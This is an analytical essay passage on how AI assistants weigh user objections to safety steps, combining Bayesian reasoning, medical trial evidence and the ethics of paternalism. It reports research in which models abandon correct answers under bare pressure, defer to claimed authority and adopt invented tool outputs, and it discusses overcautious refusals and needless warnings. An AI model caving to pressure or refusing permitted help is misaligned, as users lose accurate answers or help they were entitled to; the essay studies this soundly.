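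Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a step is needed, and users object without giving a reason to 20% of needed steps and 30% of unneeded ones. These percentages are guesses, but a small gap is plausible because people object to steps mainly for being tedious. An objection then multiplies the odds that the step is needed by 20/30, which lowers them from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A change that small justifies rechecking the step, but not skipping it.

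Now suppose the user writes that the manual for their canner gives a shorter time. If the shorter time is safe, perhaps 2% of users would report such a manual. If it is unsafe, perhaps 0.1% would, by misreading a table or making it up. The report is therefore 1/20 as likely if the shorter time is unsafe, and the odds that it is unsafe fall to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. The assistant should lean towards the manual, but because the stakes are high, it should also ask for the canner's model and the exact entry.

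Repeating an objection adds almost no new evidence, because a user who has objected once was already likely to object again. Models sometimes give the repetition more weight than that. *SPINE* (2026) tests models against a simulated user who keeps up the pressure for up to 25 turns. In that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro stuck to a correct explanation of how a metal detector works until turn 12, then dropped it when the user simply challenged it directly.

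Researchers have begun to judge models by whether they had good reason to change their answers. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence and measures how far a model's updated probabilities depart from Bayes' rule. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) add that a change of mind should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. An assistant that stops recommending jack stands because the user sounded annoyed has therefore made a mistake, even if the jack holds.

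### "I have always skipped it and been fine"

This objection contains real evidence, and its weight depends on how often skipping the step would cause trouble.

Suppose the user has skipped a step ten times without harm. If skipping it causes an accident one time in 1,000, the chance of ten safe tries is 0.999^10, or about 0.99. If skipping it is harmless, the chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99, so an assistant that began with odds of 9 to 1 that skipping the step is risky should lower them to about 8.9 to 1.

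A baker who has always skipped dissolving the yeast in warm water is in a very different position. If that ruined half of all loaves, ten good loaves in a row would happen only once in 1,024 attempts (0.5 to the power of 10). The baker's record counts about 1,000 to 1 against the idea. Even an assistant that was 99% sure the step prevented such failures should drop to about 9% and agree to the shortcut. (The baker is probably using instant yeast.)

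The table shows how strongly a clean record counts against a failure of a given frequency.

| If skipping the step caused a failure | 10 safe tries count against it by | 100 safe tries count against it by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 1,024 to 1 | more than a billion billion to 1 |
| 1 time in 10 | 2.9 to 1 | about 38,000 to 1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

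As a rule of thumb, 20-to-1 evidence against a hazard takes about three times as many safe tries as the number in which one would expect a single failure. For a hazard of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 safe tries. Personal experience can therefore settle most disputes about results and quality, where failures are common and visible, but very few about protective steps.

The calculation assumes that the user would have noticed a failure and would be around to report it. When a failure is fatal, only survivors can write to an assistant, so almost all of them have a clean record whatever the risk is. This makes ten safe jobs under a car on a jack even weaker evidence than the table suggests. The user's past attempts also have to resemble the one they are planning. For example, a record of safely canning peaches in boiling water is not evidence that peas can be canned safely the same way.

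### Claims of expertise

A user might add, "I've been a mechanic for twenty years." Such a claim is evidence if real experts would know whether the step matters and most people who make the claim are telling the truth. The assistant can't check the second condition, because it sees only text and anyone can type those words.

Suppose 70% of the people who claim to be mechanics are mechanics, and that mechanics judge correctly whether this kind of step is necessary 95% of the time, while the others are right half the time. If the step is unnecessary, 81.5% of these people will say so (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5). If it is necessary, 18.5% will still call it unnecessary. The objection is therefore about 4.4 times as likely when the step is unnecessary, so the assistant's confidence that the step is necessary falls from 90% to 67%. If everyone who claimed to be a mechanic were one, the objection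 would be 19 times as likely, and the assistant's confidence would fall to 32%.

False claims limit how high the ratio can go. Even if real mechanics never made a mistake, it would only reach 1 to 5.7. If the claim worked too well, more people would learn to make it, which would lower that limit. A hospital that gives its nurses an assistant behind a staff login avoids much of this problem, because the assistant can rely on the hospital's check.

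Expertise also has to fit the question. A mechanic quickly learns on the job whether a clamp will seal, but learns very little about a rare accident that has never happened to them. Asking what the user knows usually works better than guessing at their credentials. A pharmacist who says a certain tablet may be split can probably explain that its pellets release the drug separately, and the assistant can check that explanation regardless of who wrote it.

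Language models have tended to overrate authority. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to questions and presented it as either the user's own view or that of "a Stanford professor". When GPT-3.5 answered directly, it switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 32% of the time if the view was the user's and 77% if it was the professor's. Reasoning step by step lowered these rates to 24% and 44%. OpenAI's later o3-mini, with reasoning, switched only 1.3% of the time for the user's view and 11.6% for the professor's. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often when it reasoned, and Llama 3.1, when it reasoned, followed the user more than the professor.

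Newer models may be much better at resisting a user who claims authority without evidence. *PARROT* (2025) tests models with wrong answers backed by claimed authority. GPT-5 followed 4% of them, and the older GPT-4 followed 80%. A claimed source is a harder case. When Shapira and colleagues let models call a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer, the models often adopted it, which is reasonable if the tool is usually right. But most models shifted toward the wrong answer nearly as much when the user only reported what the tool had returned. A user could exploit that by inventing a manual entry.

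### When the standard procedure is too long: antibiotics

A user who wants to stop a seven-day antibiotic course on day four because they feel fine is objecting to one of the best-known rules in medicine, "always complete the course", and much of the usual reasoning behind that rule is wrong.

Martin Llewelyn and colleagues challenged the claim that stopping antibiotics early breeds resistant bacteria in *The Antibiotic Course Has Had Its Day* (BMJ, 2017). They traced the worry to the first years of penicillin. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming described an imaginary man who took too little penicillin for a streptococcal sore throat and passed on resistant bacteria that killed his wife. The species that usually causes these sore throats has still not become resistant to penicillin.

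Llewelyn and colleagues argued that, for most common infections, resistance is more likely to come from taking antibiotics for too long than from stopping too early. Bacteria such as *E. coli* live harmlessly in the gut and on the skin and only sometimes cause disease. Every day of treatment kills the susceptible ones and leaves more room for resistant ones, which may cause an infection later or spread to other people. Llewelyn and colleagues still accepted that too short a course can fail to cure the patient.

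Trials can test how short a course of treatment can safely be. The BALANCE trial, published as *Antibiotic Treatment for 7 versus 14 Days in Patients with Bloodstream Infections* (2024), randomly assigned 3,608 hospital patients in seven countries to 7 or 14 days of antibiotics. Within 90 days, 14.5% of those assigned to 7 days had died, compared with 16.1% of those assigned to 14. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the shorter course if they could rule out an increase in deaths of more than 4 percentage points, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 0.8 points. A patient with such an infection who asked in 2015 whether 14 days was necessary would have been asking a good question.

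A shortcut in tuberculosis treatment worked only after researchers changed the rest of the procedure. The standard treatment lasts six months, although most patients feel better within weeks. In *Four-Month Moxifloxacin-Based Regimens for Drug-Sensitive Tuberculosis* (2014), Stephen Gillespie and colleagues tested two four-month treatments that included a newer drug. Both cleared bacteria from sputum faster than the standard treatment, but 15% and 20% of the patients who followed them had a bad outcome, mostly a relapse, compared with 8% on the standard treatment. In *Four-Month Rifapentine Regimens with or without Moxifloxacin for Tuberculosis* (2021), Susan Dorman and colleagues found a four-month combination of different drugs that worked about as well as the six-month treatment.

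Short antibiotic courses can also fail in everyday infections. In a trial of children under two with ear infections, Alejandro Hoberman and colleagues (*Shortened Antimicrobial Treatment for Acute Otitis Media in Young Children*, 2016) found that treatment failed in 34% of those who took antibiotics for five days and 16% of those who took them for ten.

None of this settles whether the user should stop on day four. BALANCE tested seven days, so it cannot show that four are enough. It also excluded patients with severely weakened immune systems, infected heart valves or *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, and doctors monitored the rest. Feeling fine is weak evidence that the user can stop because, as with tuberculosis, symptoms often fade before the infection has gone, so many people who would relapse also feel fine on day four.

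Feeling better can be a good reason to stop taking an antibiotic early if a trial has tested doing so. In a Dutch pneumonia trial published in the BMJ in 2006, Rachida el Moussaoui and colleagues took 119 patients who had clearly improved after three days of amoxicillin and gave half of them a placebo for the next five days. About 90% of each group recovered. But doctors judged whether the patients had improved, and the result applies only to amoxicillin and to pneumonia that was not severe.

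So the assistant should not repeat the old slogan or agree to the shortcut. It can say that many courses are longer than necessary, that the right length depends on the infection, and that the prescriber or a pharmacist can say whether four days would be enough in this case. The user should keep taking the tablets until one of them has answered. If the user replies that the doctor has already called to say the test was negative and the antibiotic can stop, the assistant should accept this new fact.

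### How wording sways models

Models often respond more to the form of an objection than to its content. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and medicine. They then challenged each model with an answer that another model had given. The model's first answer was right in about half the cases, and in the rest the challenge proposed the right answer. The table shows the average percentage of cases in which the models switched to the proposed answer.

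| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer, in formal wording | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Another answer with full reasoning, in formal wording | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be X." | 75.7 | 92.9 |
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 31.1 | 55.7 |

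Reasoning made a challenge more persuasive, as it should, but it also led models to abandon right answers. The challenge that swayed them most, "The answer should be X", contains no reasoning. It swayed them 84.5% of the time overall, compared with 24.1% for a formally worded challenge that also gave an answer without reasoning. Casual confidence may not fully explain the gap, because the formal version also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which could have helped it keep its answer.

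Models did best when they judged both answers side by side instead of replying to a user, but GPT-4o mini did worse as a judge. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers when a user presented the full opposing argument, and 13.4% when it compared the same two arguments as a judge. An assistant might similarly write out the original step and the proposed shortcut as two candidate procedures and compare them before it replies.

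Users can also build the shortcut into a question, as in "How long do I boil the jars, since boiling kills botulism?" *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions with built-in assumptions. Models that reasoned before answering still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false assumptions. They failed more often when the user asserted the claim more strongly, although the strongest versions also demanded an article supporting the claim, which is a different request.

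### Which answers models give up

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers that GPT-4o and other models of that period gave to mathematics and medical questions. Of all 15,345 usable replies, 43.52% corrected a wrong answer and 14.66% gave up a right one. The share of corrections looks encouraging, but it depends on how often the models were wrong at first, which was at least 43.52% of the time. The challenges also argued for the right answer whenever the model was wrong, so the figure shows how models respond to good arguments, and a user who only expressed doubt could not expect the same result.

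The ratio of self-corrections to caving differed sharply by subject. Mathematics had 4,853 self-corrections and 531 cases of caving, while medicine had 1,826 self-corrections and 1,719 cases of caving. One possible reason is that a model can redo a calculation to see who is right, but often has no independent way to check a medical claim. Most disputes about protective steps are closer to the medical case.

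*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in longer medical conversations. A simulated user objected four times, moving from mild confusion to a repeated claim, a personal anecdote and finally open doubt about the AI. Some questions asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words, and others were multiple-choice questions that asked for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" about a research finding. GPT-5 kept its original position through all four objections in 83.3% of the diagnoses but only 17.4% of the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 94.2% and 38.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally badly on both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 4.7% of its diagnoses and 14.3% of its multiple-choice answers.

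On the multiple-choice questions, most models also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models defend their mistakes with more confidence, but the OpenAI models' tendency to answer "maybe" and stick to it offers a less alarming explanation. "Maybe" is the correct answer to only about a tenth of the questions in that set, so a cautious model would often be wrong and also hard to persuade. In experiments by Kim and Khashabi and by Feng and colleagues, however, models gave up wrong answers more easily than right ones in nearly every condition.

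The comparison between companies is also shaky. The researchers ran the Claude models, but not the others, without extended reasoning and with replies limited to 300 tokens (fragments of text). When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge of whether an answer had changed, it detected fewer changes in every model, though the companies' order stayed the same.

### When pushback improves accuracy

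A model that never changes its answers would score perfectly on a test for caving but would never correct its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured caving and self-correction together and worked out when a challenge does more good than harm.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers that the model then gives up, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it then corrects. The challenge repairs (1 − *a*)*c* of all answers and spoils *ak* of them, so accuracy changes by

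Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *ak*, which rearranges to

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A model that is right more often than that loses accuracy when users challenge it.

Lee tested small open models on four-option questions, challenging their answers without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was initially right on 66.0% of 1,000 questions. When challenged and allowed up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers (about 90 of 660) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147 of 340), for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 points. At those rates, the challenge would lower accuracy if the model were initially right on more than 76% of questions, the break-even point given by 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136).

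When limited to 96 tokens, the same model corrected only 12.3% of its errors and abandoned 8.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The longer reply mostly helped it find its mistakes. An assistant that opens with "You're right" or "No, you must" and only then starts to think loses this advantage.

The rule becomes more demanding as models improve. Suppose an assistant is right about 92% of the steps that users dispute and corrects half of its mistakes when challenged. Pushback will make it less accurate overall if it abandons more than about 4.3% of its right answers. The limit is lower still if giving up a protective step does more damage than leaving another mistake uncorrected. The accuracy *a* covers only the answers that users dispute, and it may be below the assistant's average if people tend to object when something is wrong.

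The same formula explains why "The answer should be X" does so much harm. On Kim and Khashabi's averages, it helps only if fewer than 55% of the disputed answers were right. For the side-by-side comparison, the threshold is 64%.

### Why another experiment found the opposite

A month before Lee's paper, Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) reported that challenges without a reason do far more harm than good. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. When the user replied only that the answer was wrong, the model gave up 71 of the 119 right answers and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. By Lee's rule, the break-even accuracy is about 20%, so such a challenge would make almost any usable model less accurate.

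*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found much the same in another Qwen model and a Llama model. The two models gave up 42 to 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected 12.5 to 14% of their wrong ones.

Room for reasoning probably explains part of the disagreement. Tran asked for short answers and never prompted the model to reason, and the correction rate of 15% is close to the 12.3% that Lee found with short replies. The kind of question matters too. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question has a one in three chance of guessing the right one, but almost no chance with an open trivia question. Thinking longer can also expose a slip in a calculation, but it can't recover a painter's name that the model never learned.

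Reply length doesn't explain why the models gave up right answers. Tran's model gave up 60% of them, while Lee's gave up only 8.4% with short replies. The multiple-choice format may have helped Lee's models keep their answers, because the right answer stayed in view and they had to pick one of four letters. Once told it was wrong, Tran's model had to produce another name or back away from answering, and both counted as giving up the right answer. The experiments also used different generations of Qwen, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

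Tran's other results fit the distinction between information and pressure. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model corrected 65 of its 81 mistakes, and it corrected nearly as many (57) when the user left out the accusation that it was wrong. When the user supplied a wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers. Tran then gave four models a sentence from a reference document. When the sentence contained the answer, the models corrected 67 to 76% of stubborn errors. When it didn't, they corrected few and abandoned 22 to 70% of answers that had been right. A user who pastes in a loosely related web page about canning could likewise lead an assistant to abandon a right answer.

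A disputed step lies somewhere between these experiments. The assistant usually has no list of options, but it can often work out an answer from what the step does, as it could with the thawed chicken.

### Why it is hard to remove caving alone

If caving had its own cause inside a model, developers could suppress it without reducing self-correction. Lee tried this with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state as it runs. In Qwen3-4B, strong enough steering cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not improve. In the two other models Lee steered, the method had little or no effect beyond that of adding a random pattern.

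Lee also tried steering only when the model's first answer seemed to be right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while perfectly identifying the right answers would have raised it by 6.9. The main limit was therefore the model's ability to detect its own mistakes. Lee ran most of these tests without letting the model reason before answering. With longer replies, the internal signals for caving and self-correction diverged, so steering might work better there, but nobody has shown that it does.

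Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger and more recent models. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each question came with a claim that contradicted the model's answer. In half the cases, the model's answer was wrong and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from such a source.

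A good reason should make an assistant much more likely to change its mind, but for Opus 5 it made a difference of only 6 points. A test that measured only caving would still make Opus 5 look far better than Sonnet 5. When the researchers told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, which the instruction had not mentioned. Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants in *SycoBench-600* and reached the compatible conclusion that being willing to change an answer does not by itself make a model good at telling right corrections from wrong ones.

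The models in Shapira and colleagues' study gave too much weight to unsupported claims. Flattery did not seem to be the cause, since they followed a user's mistaken belief about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer. They also followed sources more often as the sources' stated accuracy rose, which is the right direction under Bayes' rule.

Some recent models hardly ever give in to objections that come without evidence. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models with unsupported objections such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this". GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of its replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Across all the models, 59% of the replies that contained an apology kept the original claim, so an apology is a poor sign that a model has given in. The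 researchers did not separate right claims from wrong ones, so GPT-5.2's low rate could mean that its claims were usually right or that it keeps them even when they are wrong.

In 57% of replies about health advice, the models referred the user to an outside authority such as a doctor. That is good advice for the user who wants to stop an antibiotic on day four, because the prescriber knows what the infection is and the assistant does not. It is less useful to someone asking about kidney beans, because the assistant can explain why the beans need to be boiled.

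## When the decision belongs to the user

The user in the garage may be making a claim (that the jack will hold) or a choice (to accept the danger to save time). *Factual deference* means accepting a claim because the user made it. *Practical deference* means accepting a choice and helping with it, even if the assistant would choose differently. An assistant can defer practically without deferring factually.

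A step is worth doing when *p* × *L* > *s*. The added chance of harm from skipping it, *p*, depends on the jack and not on anyone's preferences. But the burden of the step, *s*, depends on what the user values, and so does much of the loss, *L*, when only the user is at risk. Suppose jack stands cost $3 a job and skipping them for five minutes adds a 1 in 1.7 million risk of death, about the risk of driving 50 miles on American roads. Skipping them then makes sense for anyone who values avoiding their own death at less than $5.1 million (3 × 1.7 million). The usual figure of $13 million is an average, and someone short of money may reasonably use a lower one, so that user and the assistant could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to use the stands.

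The philosopher Joel Feinberg made the same distinction in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). A patient, Richard Roe, asks Dr. Doe for a drug that Doe believes will harm him. If Roe replies that the drug is harmless, they disagree about medicine, and Doe is more likely to be right. But Roe might instead reply that he knows about the harm and expects enough pleasure to make up for it. They would then disagree about what is worth having in Roe's life, which Doe can't settle with medical expertise.

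An assistant can confuse a user's mistake with a user's choice. If it answers "You're right, five minutes is fine", it has told the user something false out of respect for their choice. If it won't explain how to fit the clamp until the user has bought jack stands, it has treated a choice as a mistake. It could instead tell the user that a car can fall off a jack without warning and that getting under it is their decision, then explain how to fit the clamp.

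Users rarely say whether they dispute the risk or accept it. The assistant can find out by asking whether they would still want the shortcut if they believed its account of the risk. Someone who says "the jack will hold" is denying the risk and has not yet made a choice to accept it that the assistant could respect.

### The argument for helping

The case for practical deference has four premises:

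1. Adults may take risks that fall only on themselves.
2. A person exercises that right only if they understand the risk.
3. A clear statement of the risk gives the user that understanding.
4. Once a user has made such a choice, the assistant should help them carry it out.

It follows that an assistant should help with the shortcut once it has clearly stated the risk. The last premise is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because a right to take a risk doesn't obviously include a right to anyone's help.

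The classic defence of the right to take risks is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, an onlooker may seize them and turn them back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is dangerous without being certain to collapse, only the person crossing can judge whether their reason is good enough, so Mill thought they should be "only warned of the danger". He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

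An assistant always has time to warn, since the user is waiting for its reply. The harm is rarely certain, though the slow-cooked kidney beans come closest. A user who eats a bowl of them undercooked will probably spend the evening vomiting, and hardly anyone would choose that to save half an hour. A user who insists anyway most likely doesn't believe the warning.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a choice isn't really voluntary, for instance because the person has the facts wrong, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary. *Hard paternalism* also allows overriding a voluntary, informed choice, for example by making someone wear a seat belt when they know the risk and would rather not. Feinberg defended the soft kind and rejected the hard kind in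 *Harm to Self* (1986). He also thought a choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people make predictable mistakes when they pursue their own goals, so preventing some choices gives them more of what they want. Shortcuts fit her argument because a run of luck can make a protective step look useless. But she is mainly defending laws, which governments can base on years of evidence and voters can repeal. An assistant has a few lines of text from one person, and its instructions may be wrong. It therefore has more reason to correct the user's mistake about the risk than to make the decision for them.

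### What a warning has to contain

Courts have had to decide what someone must know before their refusal counts as informed. Rena Truman was a patient of Claude Thomas, a family doctor in California, from 1963 to 1969. Thomas testified that he repeatedly advised her to have a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, and that she declined. He had not told her what could happen if she went without it. In 1969 another doctor found a cervical tumour too advanced to remove, and she died the next year at 30. Her two children sued Thomas, and experts testified that the test would probably have found the cancer in time to save her.

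In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient declines a test, the doctor must describe the risks that a reasonable person would want to know about before refusing it. The court overturned a jury verdict for Thomas, the doctor, because the judge had refused to tell the jury about this duty. The duty ends with the explanation, since Truman, the patient, would still have been free to refuse the test.

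By this standard, an assistant that has twice told the user to use jack stands has not yet warned them. It has to say that the car can come off the jack and crush them. To make an informed decision, the user needs to understand the main risk and the alternatives. In the case of jack stands, the assistant can explain both in two sentences.

Justice William Clark dissented, fearing that doctors would spend their time on lectures that patients hadn't asked for and would have to pay for. An assistant's lecture takes almost no time or money to produce, but the user still has to read it, and a long list of remote dangers can make the one that matters easy to miss. The court's limit on disclosure helps, because a doctor has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position.

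### When other people share the risk

The right to take risks covers only risks to oneself, and many everyday shortcuts also endanger other people. At the church potluck in Ohio, 29 people fell ill because of how one person chose to can the potatoes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

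A user who promises to eat the beans alone may still leave a jar in the cupboard for a year, and the person who opens it may not know how the user processed it. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, because the model's reply works more like a policy than a single decision. They mainly have deliberate misuse in mind, but the exercise also works for accidents. If 1,000 people ask how long to boil beans "just for me" and one in five later shares a jar, the reply has put guests in 200 households at risk. An assistant can suggest that the user tell guests how the beans were canned and let them decide whether to eat them, though few hosts are likely to do this.

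Wiring work in a rented flat can endanger both the tenant and other people. A tenant who skips the voltage test before changing a socket is mostly risking their own life, but fitting a bigger breaker because the old one keeps tripping creates a fire hazard for neighbours and later tenants. If local rules let the tenant do the work, the assistant can explain the voltage test and let the tenant decide whether to do it. It should not help fit the bigger breaker, however well the tenant understands the danger.

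Parents make decisions for their children, but they hold that authority for the child's benefit. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), which concerned a nine-year-old selling religious magazines in the street, the US Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. If a parent has lost the measuring syringe for a child's medicine and wants to guess the dose with a kitchen spoon, the assistant should insist on an accurate measure and suggest asking a pharmacist for a new syringe. The parent's willingness to accept the risk doesn't justify guessing, because the child bears that risk. If the same parent asks about hiding the taste in juice, the assistant only needs to check whether juice affects that medicine.

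To judge whether a risk is the user's own to take, an assistant can reasonably count only the people whom the hazard itself could injure. In the garage example, that includes a child playing next to the car. The user's death would also bring their family grief and perhaps the loss of an income, but Mill argued that society can bear such indirect harms for the sake of freedom, unless the person is breaking a definite duty to someone or putting someone else at definite risk. If indirect harms justified interference, people could decide nothing for themselves, not even whether to climb a mountain or ride a motorcycle.

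### Whether the user has understood

A clear warning doesn't guarantee understanding, even in a hospital. In a 2009 review of studies on surgical patients' consent, Matthew Falagas and colleagues found that patients adequately understood the risks of their operation in only 5 of the 14 studies that measured this. Those patients had usually spoken to a doctor who could see their faces and answer questions. A user can type "I understand, just tell me" in seconds, and an assistant can't see whether they have even read the warning.

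Some replies show understanding. A user who writes, "I know it could drop, so I'll only reach in with one arm" understands the danger and has changed the plan because of it. "Relax, it's a good jack" suggests that the user hasn't understood the warning. The assistant can judge roughly how much evidence to look for from Feinberg's idea that graver choices need clearer consent. If unheated fruit might discolour in the jar, a passing mention is enough. When a mistake could be fatal, the assistant can reasonably ask one direct question before going on, such as what the user would do if the jack slipped.

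An assistant shouldn't quiz users on the risks before accepting their decision. Nobody understands every risk they accept, and a standard that surgical patients often fail would rule out nearly every choice a user could make. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary warnings and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions among the faults they want Claude to avoid. The assistant should aim for the user to know the main risk and the alternatives, without asking them to justify their choice.

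An assistant reading text also can't see whether the user is an adult. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities with teenagers, offer safer alternatives and encourage them to involve a trusted adult. An assistant can't apply these principles to everyone who writes casually about cars, and Askell and colleagues warn against guessing a user's age from inconclusive clues. But if a user mentions that the car is their dad's and that he gets home at six, the assistant has a fairly good reason to suggest waiting for him.

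Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly also matters. A user who writes that they don't care whether the car falls on them is probably not weighing five minutes against a small risk, and the assistant should respond to that remark before discussing the clamp.

### Letting someone act and helping them act

Mill's argument shows that nobody should stop an adult user who understands the danger and puts nobody else at risk, but it doesn't show that anyone has to help. Mill did write that people must be free to advise each other to do whatever they are free to do, but this permits helping without requiring it. He also thought people were entitled to keep their distance from someone whose conduct they considered foolish.

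The same distinction applies in medicine. A competent patient can refuse almost any treatment but usually can't demand one that the doctor thinks would do harm. England's Court of Appeal took this view in 2005 when it ruled against Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative disease and wanted a guarantee that doctors would not withdraw tube feeding. Truman's right to refuse a test is therefore weak support for a user's right to receive dangerous instructions.

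How much help the user is asking for depends on the shortcut. The assistant usually doesn't have to write anything dangerous when a user skips a step. The user in the garage already knows how to get under a car and only wants to know about the clamp. But if the user wants to replace a step, the assistant has to write the new one. The user with the beans wants a boiling time, and a time given in a numbered list looks like a tested instruction, even with a warning above it.

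The accurate number for plain beans is the USDA's 7 to 11 hours, which the user doesn't want. If the assistant writes "boil for 3 hours" because the user has accepted the risk, it implies that three hours achieves something it doesn't. Respect for the user's choice to take a risk can't justify misleading them about it.

Several arguments support helping anyway. People use an assistant to carry out their own plans, so it has a weaker claim than a doctor to refuse on grounds of professional conscience. A patient whose doctor declines is also free to find another, whereas a handful of companies supply the assistants that more than a billion people use. If all these assistants declined, someone without other sources of advice would face something close to a ban. Refusing also withholds information that could make the shortcut safer.

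The worry about a near-ban is convincing for information about risks, which a user needs to decide at all, but less so for complete instructions. Someone who can't get an assistant to write a canning recipe can still look one up, and might learn in the process why a pressure canner is needed.

### Making a chosen shortcut safer

If the user will go ahead anyway, the assistant may do more good by reducing the danger than by refusing to help. Some surgeons do this for Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. They treat anaemia before the operation and, if the patient agrees, collect the patient's own blood during it. Other surgeons judge the operation too dangerous without a transfusion and refer the patient elsewhere.

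Whether help reduces harm overall depends on how many people it encourages. Let *q* be the share of users who go ahead after the assistant declines, and *r*₀ the risk each of them then runs. Let *g* be the share who go ahead after it helps with a safer version, and *r*₁ the risk with that version. Helping leads to less harm when *g* × *r*₁ < *q* × *r*₀, or

*r*₁ / *r*₀ < *q* / *g*.

If 60% of users would go ahead after a refusal and 90% would with help, the ratio on the right is two thirds, so the help has to cut the risk of each attempt by more than a third. If only 10% would go ahead after a refusal, the help has to cut the risk by about 89%. These percentages are guesses. The formula also counts only harm, not what the extra users gain by doing what they wanted.

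Needle exchanges, which give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, offer some evidence about *q* and *g*. Critics feared that they would encourage drug use. Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney's 2004 review for the World Health Organization found strong evidence that they reduce HIV infection and no convincing evidence of major harmful side effects. But people who visit a needle exchange are mostly injecting already, so *q* is close to 1. A user who asks "Can't I just boil them for longer?" hasn't decided yet, and may well drop the idea if the assistant offers to put the beans in the freezer.

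The best time to make a shortcut safer is therefore when the user is committed to it or has already taken it. If the jars of boiled beans are already in the cupboard, the assistant should say that throwing them out is safest and, if the user refuses, at least tell them to boil the beans for 10 minutes before eating them. If the car is already on the jack, the assistant can suggest that the user chock the wheels and keep as much of their body as possible out from under the car. Neither precaution makes the jack safe to rely on, and the assistant should say so, because a precaution that sounds official can persuade a user that the problem is solved.

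### When the assistant can decline

Declining is easiest to defend when the shortcut would endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk, as with the breaker or the child's medicine. It is also defensible when the user seems to be a child or in distress, or keeps denying the danger. The assistant also has good reason to decline when it has no honest instructions to give, as with the three-hour boiling time.

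The hard case is an informed adult who wants help with something that is likely to kill them but endangers no one else. Soft paternalism doesn't justify interfering, but declining to write instructions isn't interference in Mill's sense, because the user can still act. The assistant could reasonably decline to write the dangerous step while explaining the risk, answering questions and helping with the rest of the job. Declining is harder to justify as the danger shrinks. A 1 in 1.7 million risk of death is about the same as the risk of a 50-mile drive, so an assistant that refused to discuss the clamp would, to be consistent, also have to refuse to plan the drive.

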